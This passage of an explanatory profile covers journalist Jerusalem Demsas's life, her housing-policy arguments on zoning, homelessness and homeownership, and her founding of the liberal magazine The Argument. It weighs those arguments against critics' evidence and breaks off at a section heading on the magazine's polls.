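# Jerusalem Demsas: career, ideas on housing and liberalism, and commentary on AI

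## Who is Jerusalem Demsas, and how did she become a policy journalist?

Jerusalem Demsas (born 1995) is an American journalist who writes about public policy, above all why the United States builds too few homes where people want to live. She covered housing at Vox and then The Atlantic, and in August 2025 she founded The Argument, a liberal online magazine. Much of her work is awkward for her fellow liberals. *Jerusalem Demsas*, a short biography from The Breakthrough Institute, describes her subject as institutional failure, particularly over housing and infrastructure in Democratic states and cities. Cascade PBS's *Jerusalem Demsas* (2025) adds labour economics, federalism, race, gender and mobility, and notes that she won the American Society of Magazine Editors' 2023 ASME Next Award for journalists under 30.

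### Maryland, economics and debate

Demsas was born in Ethiopia to Eritrean parents. She came to the United States at the age of three, when her family sought asylum, and grew up in Montgomery County, Maryland, outside Washington. She connects her work with her family's experience of renting, which the Citizens Housing and Planning Council (CHPC), a New York housing organisation, described when it honoured her in *Honoring 2023's Awardees* (2023). Her family rented a townhouse in what she calls a "high opportunity area", a policy research term for a safe place with good schools and services. When her parents later divorced, her father rented an apartment within walking distance of her high school so she could stay there. A suburb that allowed only detached houses would have had no such apartment. She credits her education in part to the existence of rental homes like these.

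She then studied economics at William & Mary in Virginia, graduating in 2017. In a class on labour markets, she read a paper by David Schleicher, a law professor at Yale, that helped her organize ideas she already had from her own life. She then began reading what economists and political scientists had written about housing and local politics. CHPC says her writing draws more on economics than on biography, and her articles for Vox do rely heavily on academic papers.

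Debate took up even more of her time at college. "It wound up being the largest part of my college experience," she said in William & Mary's 2017 article *In debate world, Demsas reigns supreme*. She had nearly skipped the try-out and, by her own account, did badly at it. Four years later the American Parliamentary Debate Association, the country's oldest debating league, ranked her first and named her Speaker of the Year. She was the first Black woman and only the third woman to win the title. She was also the association's president in 2016–17.

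The format rewards quick thinking over preparation. One side speaks for seven minutes on a topic it chooses (her example was a case for interest-free student loans). The other side learns the topic only when the speech begins and has those seven minutes to work out a reply. Demsas thought this was useful because college students "tend to think the same about certain topics", and a debater has to find arguments from outside that shared view. She said she would trade her success for the way debate changed her thinking. She kept up the habit. Prospect's *Jerusalem Demsas on the fight for radical liberalism* (2025) describes her joining her opponents' podcasts and debating them on university campuses. Andrew Sullivan's *Jerusalem Demsas On Liberalism And The Dems* lists topics from a 2026 podcast with her, including the formative influence of *The Argumentative Indian*, the economist Amartya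 Sen's essays on India's tradition of public argument.

In 2017 Demsas told William & Mary that she wanted to go into politics, and after graduating she worked on political campaigns. When The Atlantic (2022) announced that it had hired her, it described her work before Vox as political communications and research on climate-change policy. She kept her interest in climate, and in her housing work she criticizes local opposition to building partly because it stops public transport from being built.

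### The vocabulary of the housing dispute

By July 2021, Demsas was a policy reporter at Vox, a news site that specialises in explaining policy, where she mainly covered housing. Her published biographies do not give her start date there.

Zoning is the set of local rules on what owners may build on their land. Many American zoning codes allow only one detached house per lot over large areas, which effectively bans apartment buildings there. Local control is the power of towns, boards and public hearings to approve or block building projects. Justin de Benedictis-Kessner, a political scientist, and Miro Weinberger, a former mayor of Burlington, Vermont, both at Harvard Kennedy School, call the result a "veto-cracy", in which established homeowners, and sometimes one unhappy neighbour, can hold up construction. Reformers usually propose that a higher level of government override the local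 one. Works in Progress' *The NIMBY problem* gives two examples: New Zealand's parliament voted in 2021 to allow three-storey townhouses on every lot across much of the country's housing land, and Montana passed a broad set of zoning reforms in 2023.

"NIMBY" ("not in my backyard") refers to residents who oppose building near their own homes, or to their opposition. The YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement responds by campaigning for cities to allow more homes. Demsas is on the YIMBY side.

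The abundance agenda is a broader programme based on the same diagnosis. Its supporters hold that rules and procedures keep housing, energy, infrastructure and innovation scarce, and that governments should remove them. It reached a wide audience through *Abundance*, the 2025 book by Ezra Klein, a co-founder of Vox, and Derek Thompson, who had been Demsas's colleague at The Atlantic. Demsas was covering some of the same issues years before the book. The Atlantic highlighted her work at Vox on why it costs so much to build things in the United States.

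### Homeowners and their neighbours

"Homeownership can bring out the worst in you", from July 2021, is a good example of her method, because it takes something most Americans regard as a virtue and examines the incentives it creates. She explained the argument a week later in a Marketplace interview, *Does owning a home turn us into worse people?* (2021). Retirement and medical care are expensive in the United States, and Americans are told that the way to build wealth is to buy a home. Owners whose savings are in one building then have reason to fear anything that might lower its value. So they begin to oppose things that would benefit the whole neighbourhood, such as public transport, affordable housing and even, during the pandemic, COVID-19 testing centres. She added that this "definitely is not a universal phenomenon".

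Demsas thinks homeowners' fears about their property values are mostly unfounded. Tripling the Bay Area's housing overnight would lower rents and probably property values too. But real proposals are more like a 200-unit building downtown or ten units in a suburb, and she saw little evidence that these change home values. Permission to build duplexes or triplexes can even raise the value of a lot, since a developer can earn more from it.

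Financial interest alone cannot explain why owners resist new building if it rarely costs them money and looser zoning sometimes makes them richer. Demsas's version of the argument requires only that owners feel threatened, and she also pointed to motives that have little to do with money. At some hearings, she said, residents warn openly that denser housing will turn their area into a ghetto, while others talk of "neighborhood character". She thinks a rule that keeps out people below a certain income works against class and racial diversity, whatever its defenders intend.

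Her figures for the wider damage deserve some caution. She told Marketplace that the failure to build more densely cuts the average worker's wages by "potentially up to $10,000 a year" and that, by one estimate, it had reduced economic growth by about 36 percent. The wage figure is an upper limit, but she then treated it as the actual loss by calling it a quarter of a worker's income.

Later research supports the central claim, at least in England. The claim is hard to test because places with many homeowners differ from places with many renters in other ways. In *Land use regulation, homeownership, and the cost of NIMBYism*, Hilber, Koster and Loumeau (2024) addressed this by using Right to Buy, the Thatcher government's policy of letting public housing tenants in England buy their homes. The policy raised homeownership for reasons separate from local attitudes to building. Where ownership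 rose, councils went on to refuse a larger share of planning applications. This fits the homevoter hypothesis, which holds that owners use local politics to protect the value of their homes. But the evidence is about places, and it does not settle how much of the resistance comes from financial interest and how much from attachment to a street as it is. England also decides on building case by case more than most American towns do.

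### What gentrification gets blamed for

In September 2021, Demsas discussed her Vox article on gentrification, roughly the arrival of better-off residents in a poor neighbourhood, on *The meaning of gentrification*, an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar. She said the sociologist Ruth Glass introduced the word in 1964 to describe middle-class people moving into working-class London. Since then people have used it for architecture, culture, shops and the physical displacement of tenants, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Demsas would prefer that policy discussions drop the term and name the specific harm, since insults from new neighbours and rising rents call for different remedies.

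Demsas acknowledged the harm gentrification had done. In Hoboken, New Jersey, she said, citing the historian Dylan Gottlieb, property owners set fire to buildings in a largely Puerto Rican area so that they could rebuild for richer tenants. Fifty-five people died and more than 8,000 lost their homes. But she also recalled that before gentrification, white residents and capital were leaving American cities, and mayors had little tax revenue to fix failing services for the people left behind. New residents with money can reverse some of that, but existing residents may not share in the benefits. Many Black families had never been able to buy homes, so they gained nothing from rising property values, and some older owners on fixed incomes had to sell when their property taxes went up. She summed up the problem by saying "it's bad that you can't afford to buy stuff from the Whole Foods," an upmarket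 grocery chain.

The most contested part of Demsas's case is her argument that demand for housing usually comes before new apartment buildings. Residents conclude that the buildings bring young professionals because they see a new block go up before the professionals arrive. But in her account, someone takes a job in Washington and then needs somewhere affordable to live. Much of the wealthy northwest of the city has allowed almost no new apartment buildings for decades, so the newcomer looks in a poorer district and either moves into a new building there or outbids a tenant for an old apartment.

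Her main evidence came from the economist Evan Mast. He looked up the previous addresses of 52,000 residents of new apartment buildings in large cities, then found who had moved into the homes they left and where those people had come from, and repeated the step for six rounds. The chain of moves reached neighbourhoods with below-median incomes, which means that even new buildings too expensive for poorer tenants freed up homes they could afford. Because the method follows vacancies through a whole housing market, it is good evidence that construction relieves pressure somewhere in the city, but weaker evidence about rents across the road from a new building. Demsas called new apartment buildings, together with affordable housing, one of the best tools against displacement within gentrifying neighbourhoods, a claim that also needs local evidence.

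Demsas was harshest about residents of rich, mostly white districts that block apartments. They push newcomers into poorer districts but stay out of the conflict that follows. She called them "segregationist" and said she did not use the term lightly. She proposed building more homes, including in the rich districts, and giving poorer residents more money so that they can afford to stay and enjoy the changes.

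### Discrimination against renters

Besides housing supply, Demsas wrote about racial discrimination by landlords, in a report Vox published on 7 December 2021. A short extract appears in UC Irvine's *Black and Hispanic renters experience discrimination in almost every major American city* (2021). The report drew on a new correspondence study, *Racial Discrimination and Housing Outcomes in the United States Rental Market* (Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins, 2021), in which researchers sent messages that differed only in the sender's name.

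*Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised experiments, describes the study. In 2020 the researchers used software to send 25,428 inquiries about 8,476 online apartment listings in the 50 largest American rental markets. Each property manager received three inquiries over three days, in random order, from invented people whose names most Americans would read as Black, Hispanic or white. Managers replied to about 60 percent of inquiries from white-sounding names. The rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for Black-sounding names and 2.8 points lower for Hispanic ones.

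The gaps varied widely between cities. In Chicago the gap between Black and white names was 20.2 points, and in Louisville, Kentucky, the gap for Hispanic names was 13.7. In some cities one group fared much worse than the other, which suggests that managers were reacting to particular groups and were not simply hostile to all minorities.

David Neumark, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, who has studied both methods, told Demsas by email that correspondence studies allow far larger samples. Audit studies, he said, are harder to carry out but can show "whether the final transaction (getting an apartment, a job, etc.) actually happens". Christensen and colleagues partly addressed this limitation of correspondence studies by checking who eventually rented the apartments. Where a manager had ignored a Black or Hispanic inquirer, the next tenant was 17.3 percent less likely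 to be Black or Hispanic.

The headline was a little stronger than the paper, whose abstract refers to discrimination in "the majority of U.S. cities" and to important regional differences. The subject also overlaps only partly with her other work, since looser zoning would give rejected renters more listings to try but would not make landlords answer their emails.

### The Weeds and the move to The Atlantic

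Demsas also co-hosted *The Weeds*, Vox's podcast about the details of public policy. Vox later described its premise as "Politics is how people achieve power. Policy is what they do with it."

One of her last episodes gives an idea of the format. Vox lists her as a host with Dylan Matthews and Dara Lind for a discussion of the February 2022 vote that removed members of San Francisco's school board. The reading list included the case for the recall, a removed board president's account of it, and research on whether students gain much from selective schools. The hosts then discussed an unrelated research paper on how the "Great Resignation", the wave of Americans quitting their jobs, affected inflation. In another episode, *AMA time with Dylan, German, and Jerusalem*, she answered listeners' questions with Matthews and German Lopez.

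*The Atlantic hires Demsas as staff writer* (Ahmed, 2022) reported on 16 February 2022 that Demsas was leaving her job to join the magazine the following month, where she would cover housing and the economy. Jeffrey Goldberg, The Atlantic's editor in chief, said in the announcement that she was "naturally drawn to counterintuitive ideas and arguments".

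## What did she argue at The Atlantic about housing and local government?

At The Atlantic, Demsas moved from her main question at Vox, why homeowners object to new building, to why those objections so often succeed. In her April 2022 essay *Community input is bad, actually*, she described the American way of approving projects as "whoever yells the loudest and longest wins". She partly blamed it for the housing shortage, for missing public transport and for the lack of renewable energy in even the most progressive states. She left The Atlantic in summer 2025 to start her own magazine.

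Demsas argued that rents rise because the country has too few homes, and that it has too few because local rules forbid many homes and local procedures let residents block others. She argued that the residents who use those procedures are unrepresentative, so each new opportunity to object gives more power to people who already had it. She therefore wanted state governments to take over many of these decisions, because voters have a better idea of who runs their state than of who runs their local government, and can vote state officials out.

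### From a shortage of homes to homelessness

In 2022 Demsas put the national shortage at nearly 3.8 million homes, and in PBS's *Who Is Responsible for the U.S. Housing Crisis?* (2024) she said several estimates were around 4 million. She explained that when a city stops building, rich people take homes that poorer people would otherwise have had, which is why some New Yorkers on six-figure salaries live in tiny, run-down apartments. Evan Mast's study describes the same chain of moves in the opposite direction.

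Some on the left blame large investors for high prices. Lewyn (2024), in *YIMBY Right And Left*, reports Demsas's reply that institutional investors bought just 3 percent of homes in 2021 and that the states where investors are most active are not the most expensive. One document put investors' share of sales in metropolitan Atlanta at 42.8 percent, but that figure included small landlords. Investors can still do a lot of local damage that national averages don't show. The New Republic's *More Building Won't Make Housing Affordable* draws on a book about Atlanta by Dan Immergluck, an urban studies professor. He writes that after the foreclosure crisis, private equity firms targeted the city's Black neighbourhoods, and tens of thousands of houses passed from homeowners to investors. This is a serious objection to how Atlanta handled the crisis, but it doesn't explain high prices in San Francisco.

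In December 2022, Demsas wrote about homelessness, the worst consequence of the housing shortage, in her Atlantic essay *The Obvious Answer to Homelessness*. Cities with booming, well-paid industries also need nurses and day-care staff, and all these workers need homes. If a city adds jobs without building homes, rents rise until some people have nowhere to live. Demsas compares this to a game of musical chairs in which the first child to lose has a sprained ankle and the next few are too anxious to play well. The ankle may explain why the first child lost, but someone had to lose because there were too few chairs. Addiction, illness or divorce can likewise explain who becomes homeless, but not how many people do.

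She supported this by comparing cities, relying on *Homelessness Is a Housing Problem*, a book by Gregg Colburn, a professor at the University of Washington, and the data scientist Clayton Page Aldern. They found that rents and vacancy rates could account for the high rates of homelessness in coastal cities, but drug use, mental illness and poverty could not. She told KCRW, a Los Angeles radio station, that Detroit and Philadelphia have many poor people but far less homelessness than Los Angeles or Seattle, because they still have cheap homes. Lewyn notes a similar comparison in Demsas's book, that homelessness follows housing costs more closely than it follows overdose deaths.

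She sometimes pushed this too far. In Lemonada Media's *The Blue State Homelessness Crisis*, she called addiction, mental illness and poverty "fixed things" that have existed throughout American history. But Commonweal, a Catholic magazine that accepts her main conclusion, points out that fentanyl and very pure methamphetamine have become much more widespread in recent years. Since addiction is not fixed over time, her argument better explains why homelessness differs between Seattle and Detroit than why it got worse in any one city.

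In "The Root Cause of the Homelessness Crisis", from July 2023, Demsas addressed the theory that homeless people move to California for its weather or its services. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had just published a survey of homeless adults in the state, which she discussed on The Ezra Klein Show. The survey drew on nearly 3,200 questionnaires and 365 in-depth interviews, according to that episode, *What We Learned From the Deepest Look at Homelessness in Decades* (2023). Its main finding was that 90 percent had lost their last housing in California and 75 percent still lived in the same county, according to UCSF's *California Statewide Study Investigates Causes and Impacts of Homelessness* (2023). Many of those who had lost their housing elsewhere had earlier ties to the state. Demsas added that people who have just lost their homes can rarely afford to move a family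 across the country.

Planetizen's *New Study Debunks Homeless Migration Theory* (2023) lists loss of income as the most common reason people gave for losing their housing, followed by conflict in the household and worry about imposing on friends or relatives. Where homes are cheap, someone who quarrels with a roommate can move to another home. Works in Progress' *Why housing shortages cause homelessness* (2024) describes Diona, a 17-year-old with a three-month-old son, whose mother gave her a week to leave because the home was too crowded. In an expensive city, friends and family have fewer spare rooms to offer.

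The survey is strong evidence against the migration theory but weaker evidence that rents are the root cause. It covers only one expensive state and doesn't compare it with a cheap one, so Demsas still needs Colburn and Aldern's work to support the claim about rents.

### Local rules and the people who defend them

Demsas told PBS that the country met a similar shortage after the Second World War by building suburbs. Once the land within commuting distance had filled up, the next step was to build more densely, but local governments mostly refused to allow it, and building slowed. She gave the example of the starter home of about 1,500 square feet, which she said is now illegal on most residential land. She then cited minimums of 5,000 or 10,000 square feet, and in some places a full acre. Those look like rules about lots, so she seems to have confused lot size with house size. But large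 minimum lots do make small houses uneconomic, because each buyer has to pay for so much land.

Hamilton (2024) writes in *More Housing, Less Participatory Democracy* that construction peaked in the early 1970s at 11 new homes a year per 1,000 people. It fell to about 5.5 in 1975, a low point for the decade, and the country has not reached even that rate since 2006. Because zoning is about a century old, Hamilton, a housing researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, puts more weight on the procedures that cities have added since the 1960s.

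Demsas thinks each town behaves reasonably from its own point of view. A suburb that keeps its parks and leaves apartments to neighbouring towns avoids the noise and traffic, but when every suburb does this, the region has too little housing. She said on PBS that Los Angeles approved more than a billion dollars for affordable housing to get people off the streets, then could not find neighbourhoods that would accept the buildings.

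Defenders of local control reply that this is what voters want. Demsas answers that the people at hearings are mostly "white, affluent homeowners", and research on Massachusetts supports her. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) coded thousands of instances of citizens speaking about housing at planning and zoning meetings, then matched the speakers to a voter file. Older people, men, long-time residents, homeowners and people who vote in local elections were all more likely to speak. The journalist Patrick Sisson reports that the same team studied nearly 100 communities around Boston and found that about 95 percent of those attending were white, compared with 80 percent of the area's population. He also cites another study by the team, in which 63 percent opposed the project under discussion and 15 percent supported it.

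These figures undermine the idea that the people who speak at a hearing are a representative sample of the town's residents. They don't show whether the speakers get their way, since a board can ignore them.

Even people who favour growth in general may oppose it nearby. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote a widely read essay urging America to build, but Demsas found that he and his wife had written to their Bay Area suburb to oppose allowing apartment buildings there. She concludes that making it easier to object "only amplifies the voices of people who already have" power. She distinguishes democracy, in which citizens hold a government to account together, from "institutional capture", in which individuals do so one by one.

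Demsas passes rather quickly over why residents acquired these rights. Hamilton recounts that federal programmes had paid to demolish neighbourhoods, often Black ones, to make room for highways and public housing. Public hearings were partly a response to that. Poor neighbourhoods can still use them. In Detroit, The New Republic reports, activists won an agreement requiring developers to include low-cost housing, jobs and green space. Demsas would presumably say that such victories are rare and that the typical hearing favours the rich, which fits the Boston evidence. But a state law that guaranteed developers their permits would take bargaining power from Detroit's activists as well as from Andreessen. Poor residents would benefit overall only if they gained more from new homes in the suburbs that now exclude them than they lost in bargaining power.

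### Moving decisions to the states

In an interview with The Urbanist, a Seattle news site, Demsas said her main remedy was for states to take over "the levers of power" from local governments (Argerious 2024, *Jerusalem Demsas on How Housing Became a Crisis*). First, a state government has to weigh the interests of both the suburb that wants to exclude people and the people that suburb excludes, because it answers to both. Second, voters can hold a state government responsible. A resident angry about rents might blame the city council, the mayor, the zoning commissioner, the historic preservation board or the county, and Demsas doubts that even an expert could say which of them is at fault. In Hamilton's summary of the argument, state elections also have more competition between parties and better-informed voters.

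One difficulty with her proposal is that homeowners vote in state elections too. In *The Homeownership Society Was a Mistake*, Demsas (2022) called their power in American politics "unmatched". She cited a 2018 survey in which most mayors said they were seriously concerned about affordability, but fewer than 25 percent agreed that it would be better if prices in their city fell. Three years later, after a steep rise in prices, the figure was still only 40 percent. Her proposal can work only if homeowners who would fight a building next door feel less strongly about a law that allows such buildings everywhere.

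There is some evidence for this. By 2024 Montana, Oregon, Washington, California, Arizona, Texas and Florida had begun passing laws to allow more housing, and Demsas told PBS that essentially every major bill had needed votes from both parties. California alone has passed dozens of these laws, and Hamilton credits those enacted since 2016 with tens of thousands of new homes. That gain is small compared with a shortage of 4 million.

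Hamilton, who agrees with Demsas about states, also describes how towns evade state housing laws. After a state legalises a second home on a lot, such as a garden cottage, local officials invent new obstacles, and legislators have to return year after year to remove them. Works in Progress is more pessimistic about preemption, the legal term for a state overriding its towns. Opponents delay the laws locally, challenge them in court and sometimes get them repealed, and on past experience preemption is as likely to provoke this resistance as to produce more housing. The magazine prefers reforms that let residents vote for more building. Demsas's list of states shows that such preemption laws can pass but leaves open whether they will last. In December 2024, Rachel Cohen wrote in Vox that Demsas was among those who want bolder intervention than incremental reform.

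Hamilton suggests going through the courts. In *Euclid v. Ambler* (1926), the Supreme Court allowed towns to zone land without compensating its owners. Two law professors, the libertarian Ilya Somin and the progressive Joshua Braver, want the Court to overturn that decision, so that a town would have to pay owners for restricting housing unless it could show a health or safety reason. This could remove more barriers, and faster. It would also leave voters little say in the matter, which conflicts with Demsas's case for making elected governments more accountable.

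### Whom the new homes would help

The New Republic quotes Demsas's view that the obvious response to a shortage is to "build a bunch of homes" and objects that building more will not house the poorest. Vinit Mukhija, an urban planning professor at UCLA who wants more homes on single-family lots, concedes that the market alone is unlikely to provide decent housing for people on low or moderate incomes. The magazine's main example is Atlanta, where between 2000 and 2019 the metropolitan population grew from 4 million to 6.1 million, the number of expensive rentals doubled, and the number of cheap ones fell by 20 percent.

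Atlanta shows that a region can build a great deal and still lose its cheap apartments, but it doesn't show that building caused the loss, because demand grew by half over the same period. The point about the poorest is harder to dismiss, and Demsas mostly accepts it. She told Argerious that social housing or market-rate housing can meet a shortage, and that "all of the above can be a strategy". Her own childhood supports this. Her family lived in townhouses that deregulation alone would not have produced. They existed because of inclusionary zoning, which requires developers to include cheaper homes in their projects.

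*Post Neoliberal Housing Policy* (2025), a law article, makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that a focus on zoning, even as the main cause, misses more basic structural problems in housing markets. Demsas does treat zoning as the main cause, so her priorities differ from the article's, even if some of their remedies could overlap.

The disagreement is sharpest in Los Angeles. After the wildfires of January 2025, Demsas argued in "To Rebuild Los Angeles, Fix Zoning" that California should put more homes in dense urban areas, away from the danger of fire. She blamed persistent local objectors and anti-development Democrats for making it hard to build anywhere. Phenomenal World (2025) describes developers in the city buying old apartment buildings, evicting some tenants who have lived there for ten, twenty or thirty years, and putting up something larger, with a few affordable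 units in exchange for extra height. It also reports that loosening the rules has done nothing to lower rents. The evictions can't establish that, since rents might have risen faster without the new buildings, but they do serious harm to the tenants.

Whether new housing displaces people depends largely on which land a city opens up. Single-family houses make up more than half the homes in Los Angeles County, and adding a unit behind one of them usually evicts nobody. By 2018, these added units accounted for a fifth of new housing permits in the city of Los Angeles. This is close to what Demsas had wanted since her Vox article on gentrification, in which she asked rich districts to take their share of new housing.

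### Against the homeownership society

In a December 2022 essay, Demsas goes beyond zoning to examine the belief that ordinary people should build wealth by buying a home. She thinks American policy contradicts itself because politicians promise that housing will be both affordable, which requires prices to stay low, and a good investment, which requires them to keep rising. When prices rise, current owners gain at the expense of the next buyers, who are usually younger.

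She also argues that homeownership is a worse investment than its reputation suggests. A family that puts its savings into one house is betting on one local economy, and may have to sell just when a big employer leaves. An economist at the National Association of Realtors calculated that from 2011 to 2021 about 86 percent of the wealth associated with owning came from rising prices, with little from paying off the mortgage. Demsas concludes that most of the gain is luck. Ownership looks especially good over that period because it begins soon after a crash and ends in a boom. Another of her figures is skewed the other way. People who owned in 2007 and sold in 2018 earned an average of 0.9 percent a year, and Black sellers earned 0.4 percent. Together, the two figures show how much returns depend on timing better than either does alone.

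After controlling for schools, crime and access to businesses, researchers at the Brookings Institution found that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were worth 23 percent less, or about $48,000 less each, than homes in places with few or no Black residents. Between 2005 and 2009, the median net worth of Black households fell by 53 percent, compared with 17 percent for white households. So encouraging more Black families to buy homes, a common proposal for closing the wealth gap, may expose them to more risk for a smaller return.

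Demsas wants governments to stop trying to protect property values, end the tax benefits for homeowners and help poorer households save through index funds, which spread money across many companies. She also wants to improve renting through more oversight of landlords, lawyers for tenants facing eviction, rent stabilisation and, above all, enough new housing that landlords have to compete. Rent stabilisation is an unusual policy for a YIMBY to support, since many economists think it discourages building.

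The essay drew replies from writers who also want more homes. In *We Need a Better Homeownership Society*, Barro argued that Americans will always dream of owning and that reformers should be humble about changing people's values. He would persuade owners to want low and stable prices. Demsas had asked whether homes can gain value for owners and stay cheap for buyers, and had answered "We can't." Market Urbanism's *The Homeownership Society Can Be Fixed* quoted her question and replied "I think we can." That reply is partly right, since looser zoning can raise the value of a lot, as Demsas had said when she was at Vox, while lowering the cost of each home on it. But only owners who sell or redevelop collect that gain, and it shrinks as more land becomes available for building.

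Barro then invited her onto his podcast to discuss it. In March 2026, Demsas (2026) continued the argument in *Stop trying to make me buy a house*, where she accused Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Moreno of reviving a bipartisan case against renters. She asked readers to imagine being 18 and having to choose between staying with their parents and buying a home.

### The book and the podcast

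*On the Housing Crisis: Land, Development, Democracy* came out on 3 September 2024 and collects Demsas's Atlantic essays from 2022 and 2023. Most of its reviewers already agreed with her. Lewyn, a law professor, read it alongside James Burling's *Nowhere to Live*, a pro-housing book for conservatives, and thought Demsas had written the version for liberals. He found her responses to her opponents the most interesting part. Unlike Demsas, Burling also attacks rent control and inclusionary zoning.

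Kriston Capps of Bloomberg thought Demsas stood out among supporters of building more housing for her account of how the crisis came about: "From sea to shining sea, Americans voted for it." That fits only half of her argument. Americans did elect the officials who wrote the zoning codes, but Demsas also complains that the few people who attend hearings can overrule everyone who doesn't, and she told PBS that most Americans pay little attention to local politics.

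Looking back over the essays, Demsas told Argerious that she had changed her mind about why people resist new housing. Early in her career she believed the reason was property values, and that owners would come round once shown they would profit. After interviewing many of them, she decided that "property values" often stands for a picture of the good life: a detached house, a quiet street, two cars in the garage. Some of this is prejudice about race or class, and some is a vague fear that any change will be for the worse. This explanation fills the gap in her Vox account of homeowners. It also means owners are harder to persuade, which strengthens her case for taking the decision elsewhere.

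In the same interview, she described herself as an advocate for ideas who would not campaign for particular groups or candidates. She most wanted to be read by whoever was advising Donald Trump on housing, because she worried that his campaign and the conservative Heritage Foundation were turning against a cause that had always had bipartisan support.

Demsas also hosted *Good on Paper*, a weekly Atlantic podcast. According to Cascade PBS, she asks in each episode whether a commonly held belief or a fast-developing worldview is right. In 2023, she won the ASME Next Award and became a visiting fellow at Johns Hopkins University's Center for Economy and Society.

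## Why did she found The Argument, and what kind of magazine is it?

On 18 August 2025, a few weeks after leaving The Atlantic, Demsas launched The Argument on Substack with the motto "Join us. We're libbing out." She thought liberals had become bad at making the case for liberalism. Liberal Currents' *Liberalism's Positive Vision Must Be the Open Society* quotes her complaint that liberals used to stand for things and now seem only to stand against them. In her launch statement, reported in Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* (Tani, 2025), she dismissed 5,000-word treatises on liberal democracy and lectures about its enemies as ways to persuade anyone. She thought people would come round if they believed liberalism best protected the prosperous, safe and free lives they already wanted.

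Those enemies are mainly the post-liberals, a group of thinkers and politicians, mostly on the right, who reject liberalism as the basis of politics. Demsas told Prospect that conservatives who had taken up the label, including Vice President JD Vance, prompted her to start the magazine. At a national conservative conference in Washington, she heard Senator Eric Schmitt say, in her paraphrase, that being American is about more than the ideas a person holds.

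She also had practical reasons, which she explained to Cardiff Garcia in The New Bazaar's *Attention and the Possibility of Persuasion* (2025). She wanted to move faster than a large organisation allows, try short videos, and influence other people's writing by commissioning and editing it. She had also noticed that people respond far more to a book or a magazine than to any number of articles making the same point. She worried more about public humiliation than about money. Her father asked her to imagine herself six months later, first if fear of failing had kept her from trying, and then if she had tried and failed.

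### What she means by liberalism

Demsas set out her principles in an opening essay, "How do we live with each other?" According to Sohrab Ahmari's hostile review in UnHerd (2025), she began with William F. Buckley, founder of the conservative magazine National Review, and argued that liberals now define themselves by what they oppose, as his movement once did. She then drew on the philosopher John Locke and the political theorist Judith Shklar for a set of core freedoms: to marry whom you love, read what you choose and speak your mind. She also included some welfare provision, which separates her from strict libertarians.

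She gave Garcia a more practical definition of liberals as people who have decided to find ways to live with difference and limit how much coercion anyone faces. As a Christian, she has to share a country with people whose ideas her religion may count as blasphemy, and institutions such as free speech and tolerance make this possible. But she also thinks liberalism should enable people to live a good life, and she doubts that someone hooked on a screen all day is free, even if nobody is forcing them to watch. These two aims can conflict, because protecting people from an addictive product usually means restricting those who sell it or want to use it. Demsas presents this as an open question for the magazine to work on.

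By this definition, a liberal can be on the left or the right. Demsas calls herself a "left liberal" and counts libertarians and some conservatives as liberals, but not post-liberals. She will publish writers she only partly agrees with. For example, she would let an opponent of abortion rights defend free speech in the magazine, but not argue against abortion rights there.

### Why she argues with opponents

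Demsas wrote in The Argument's launch note that illiberal media have an easy job because a story about murderous migrants immediately frightens people. She saw no liberal equivalent, so she proposed to compete for attention by staging arguments. She promised to publish socialists, moderates, libertarians and centre-right conservatives as long as they cared about facts and would engage directly with the other side. She complained that too many writers talk past each other and criticise indirectly.

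She thinks persuasion works, but slowly and often without people noticing. She told Garcia that early in the online fights over housing, anyone who said more building would lower rents was harshly attacked. Many of the same critics now say they always agreed. She also thinks facts limit what persuasion can do, and doubts that Donald Trump could have turned voters against immigration without real disorder at the border. She doesn't claim to know what any single article achieves.

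After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, writers on the left argued about whether to engage with people like him. Demsas said liberals who wanted to draw a line "don't have the marker anymore", because they had lost the culture as well as the election. She told Prospect that she could not exclude Kirk's admirers even if she wanted to, and that giving up on persuading them would be "preaching nihilism". She does not think everyone has a duty to persuade them, so people who find such conversations upsetting can leave them to those who are good at them. Her editorial policy on abortion limits what she will publish, but she is much more open about whom she will talk to.

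She applies the same reasoning to X, formerly Twitter. She says liberals should stay there despite Elon Musk's ownership because lawmakers still use the site and leaving would give ground to the right.

Polling by her own magazine complicates this advice. After the shootings in Minneapolis in January 2026, people who got their news from X (formerly Twitter) were the only group of Americans in which more than 40 percent viewed Immigration and Customs Enforcement favourably. They were also the only news audience evenly split on Trump. Lakshya Jain, who runs the polls, reported this in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* (Jain, 2026), and allowed that the site may simply attract such people. He has taken social media off his phone and cut his posting by a factor of ten. His figures suggest that X has plenty of people for a liberal to persuade, and if lawmakers mistake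 it for the country, they would be misled further if liberals left. But the figures also suggest that the site could mislead liberals who use it to find out what voters think.

### Money, staff and the abundance movement

Demsas is both editor-in-chief and chief executive. She told Tani that the company had raised about $4 million at a valuation of $20 million. The investors included:

- Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation of the former energy trader John Arnold
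- Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving
- Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe
- Rachel Pritzker, Susan Mandel, Gaurav Kapadia, Simone Coxe and John Wolthuis

Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen, also gave a grant.

The first staff writers were Kelsey Piper, from Vox, and Jordan Weissmann, a former political editor at Semafor. Jain became director of political data and Kate Crawford chief of staff. The contributors included Derek Thompson, the blogger Matthew Yglesias, the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig, the climate journalist Robinson Meyer, and David Schleicher, the law professor whose paper had impressed Demsas as a student. The company has remained small, with between one and ten employees according to *The Argument*, a listing on Abundance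 Network's job board. The Argument says paying subscribers get at least five articles a week on three broad subjects: growth, technology, and gender and families.

Demsas told Tani that the magazine would have no "formal relationship" with the abundance movement, though she called abundance liberalism "certainly a central part" of its coverage of growth. No evidence of shared ownership or control has emerged, but the informal ties are close. In May 2025 an invitation to prospective funders described a "pro-abundance magazine", according to Revolving Door Project (2025), a press release from a left-leaning watchdog group. Thompson, who co-wrote *Abundance*, has a regular column. Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring, advertised the first jobs, and Crawford is an editor there. In its job board listing, the magazine promises to champion "abundance over scarcity". It is fair to treat The Argument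 as an independent company that shares the movement's ideas and many of its people.

### The polls

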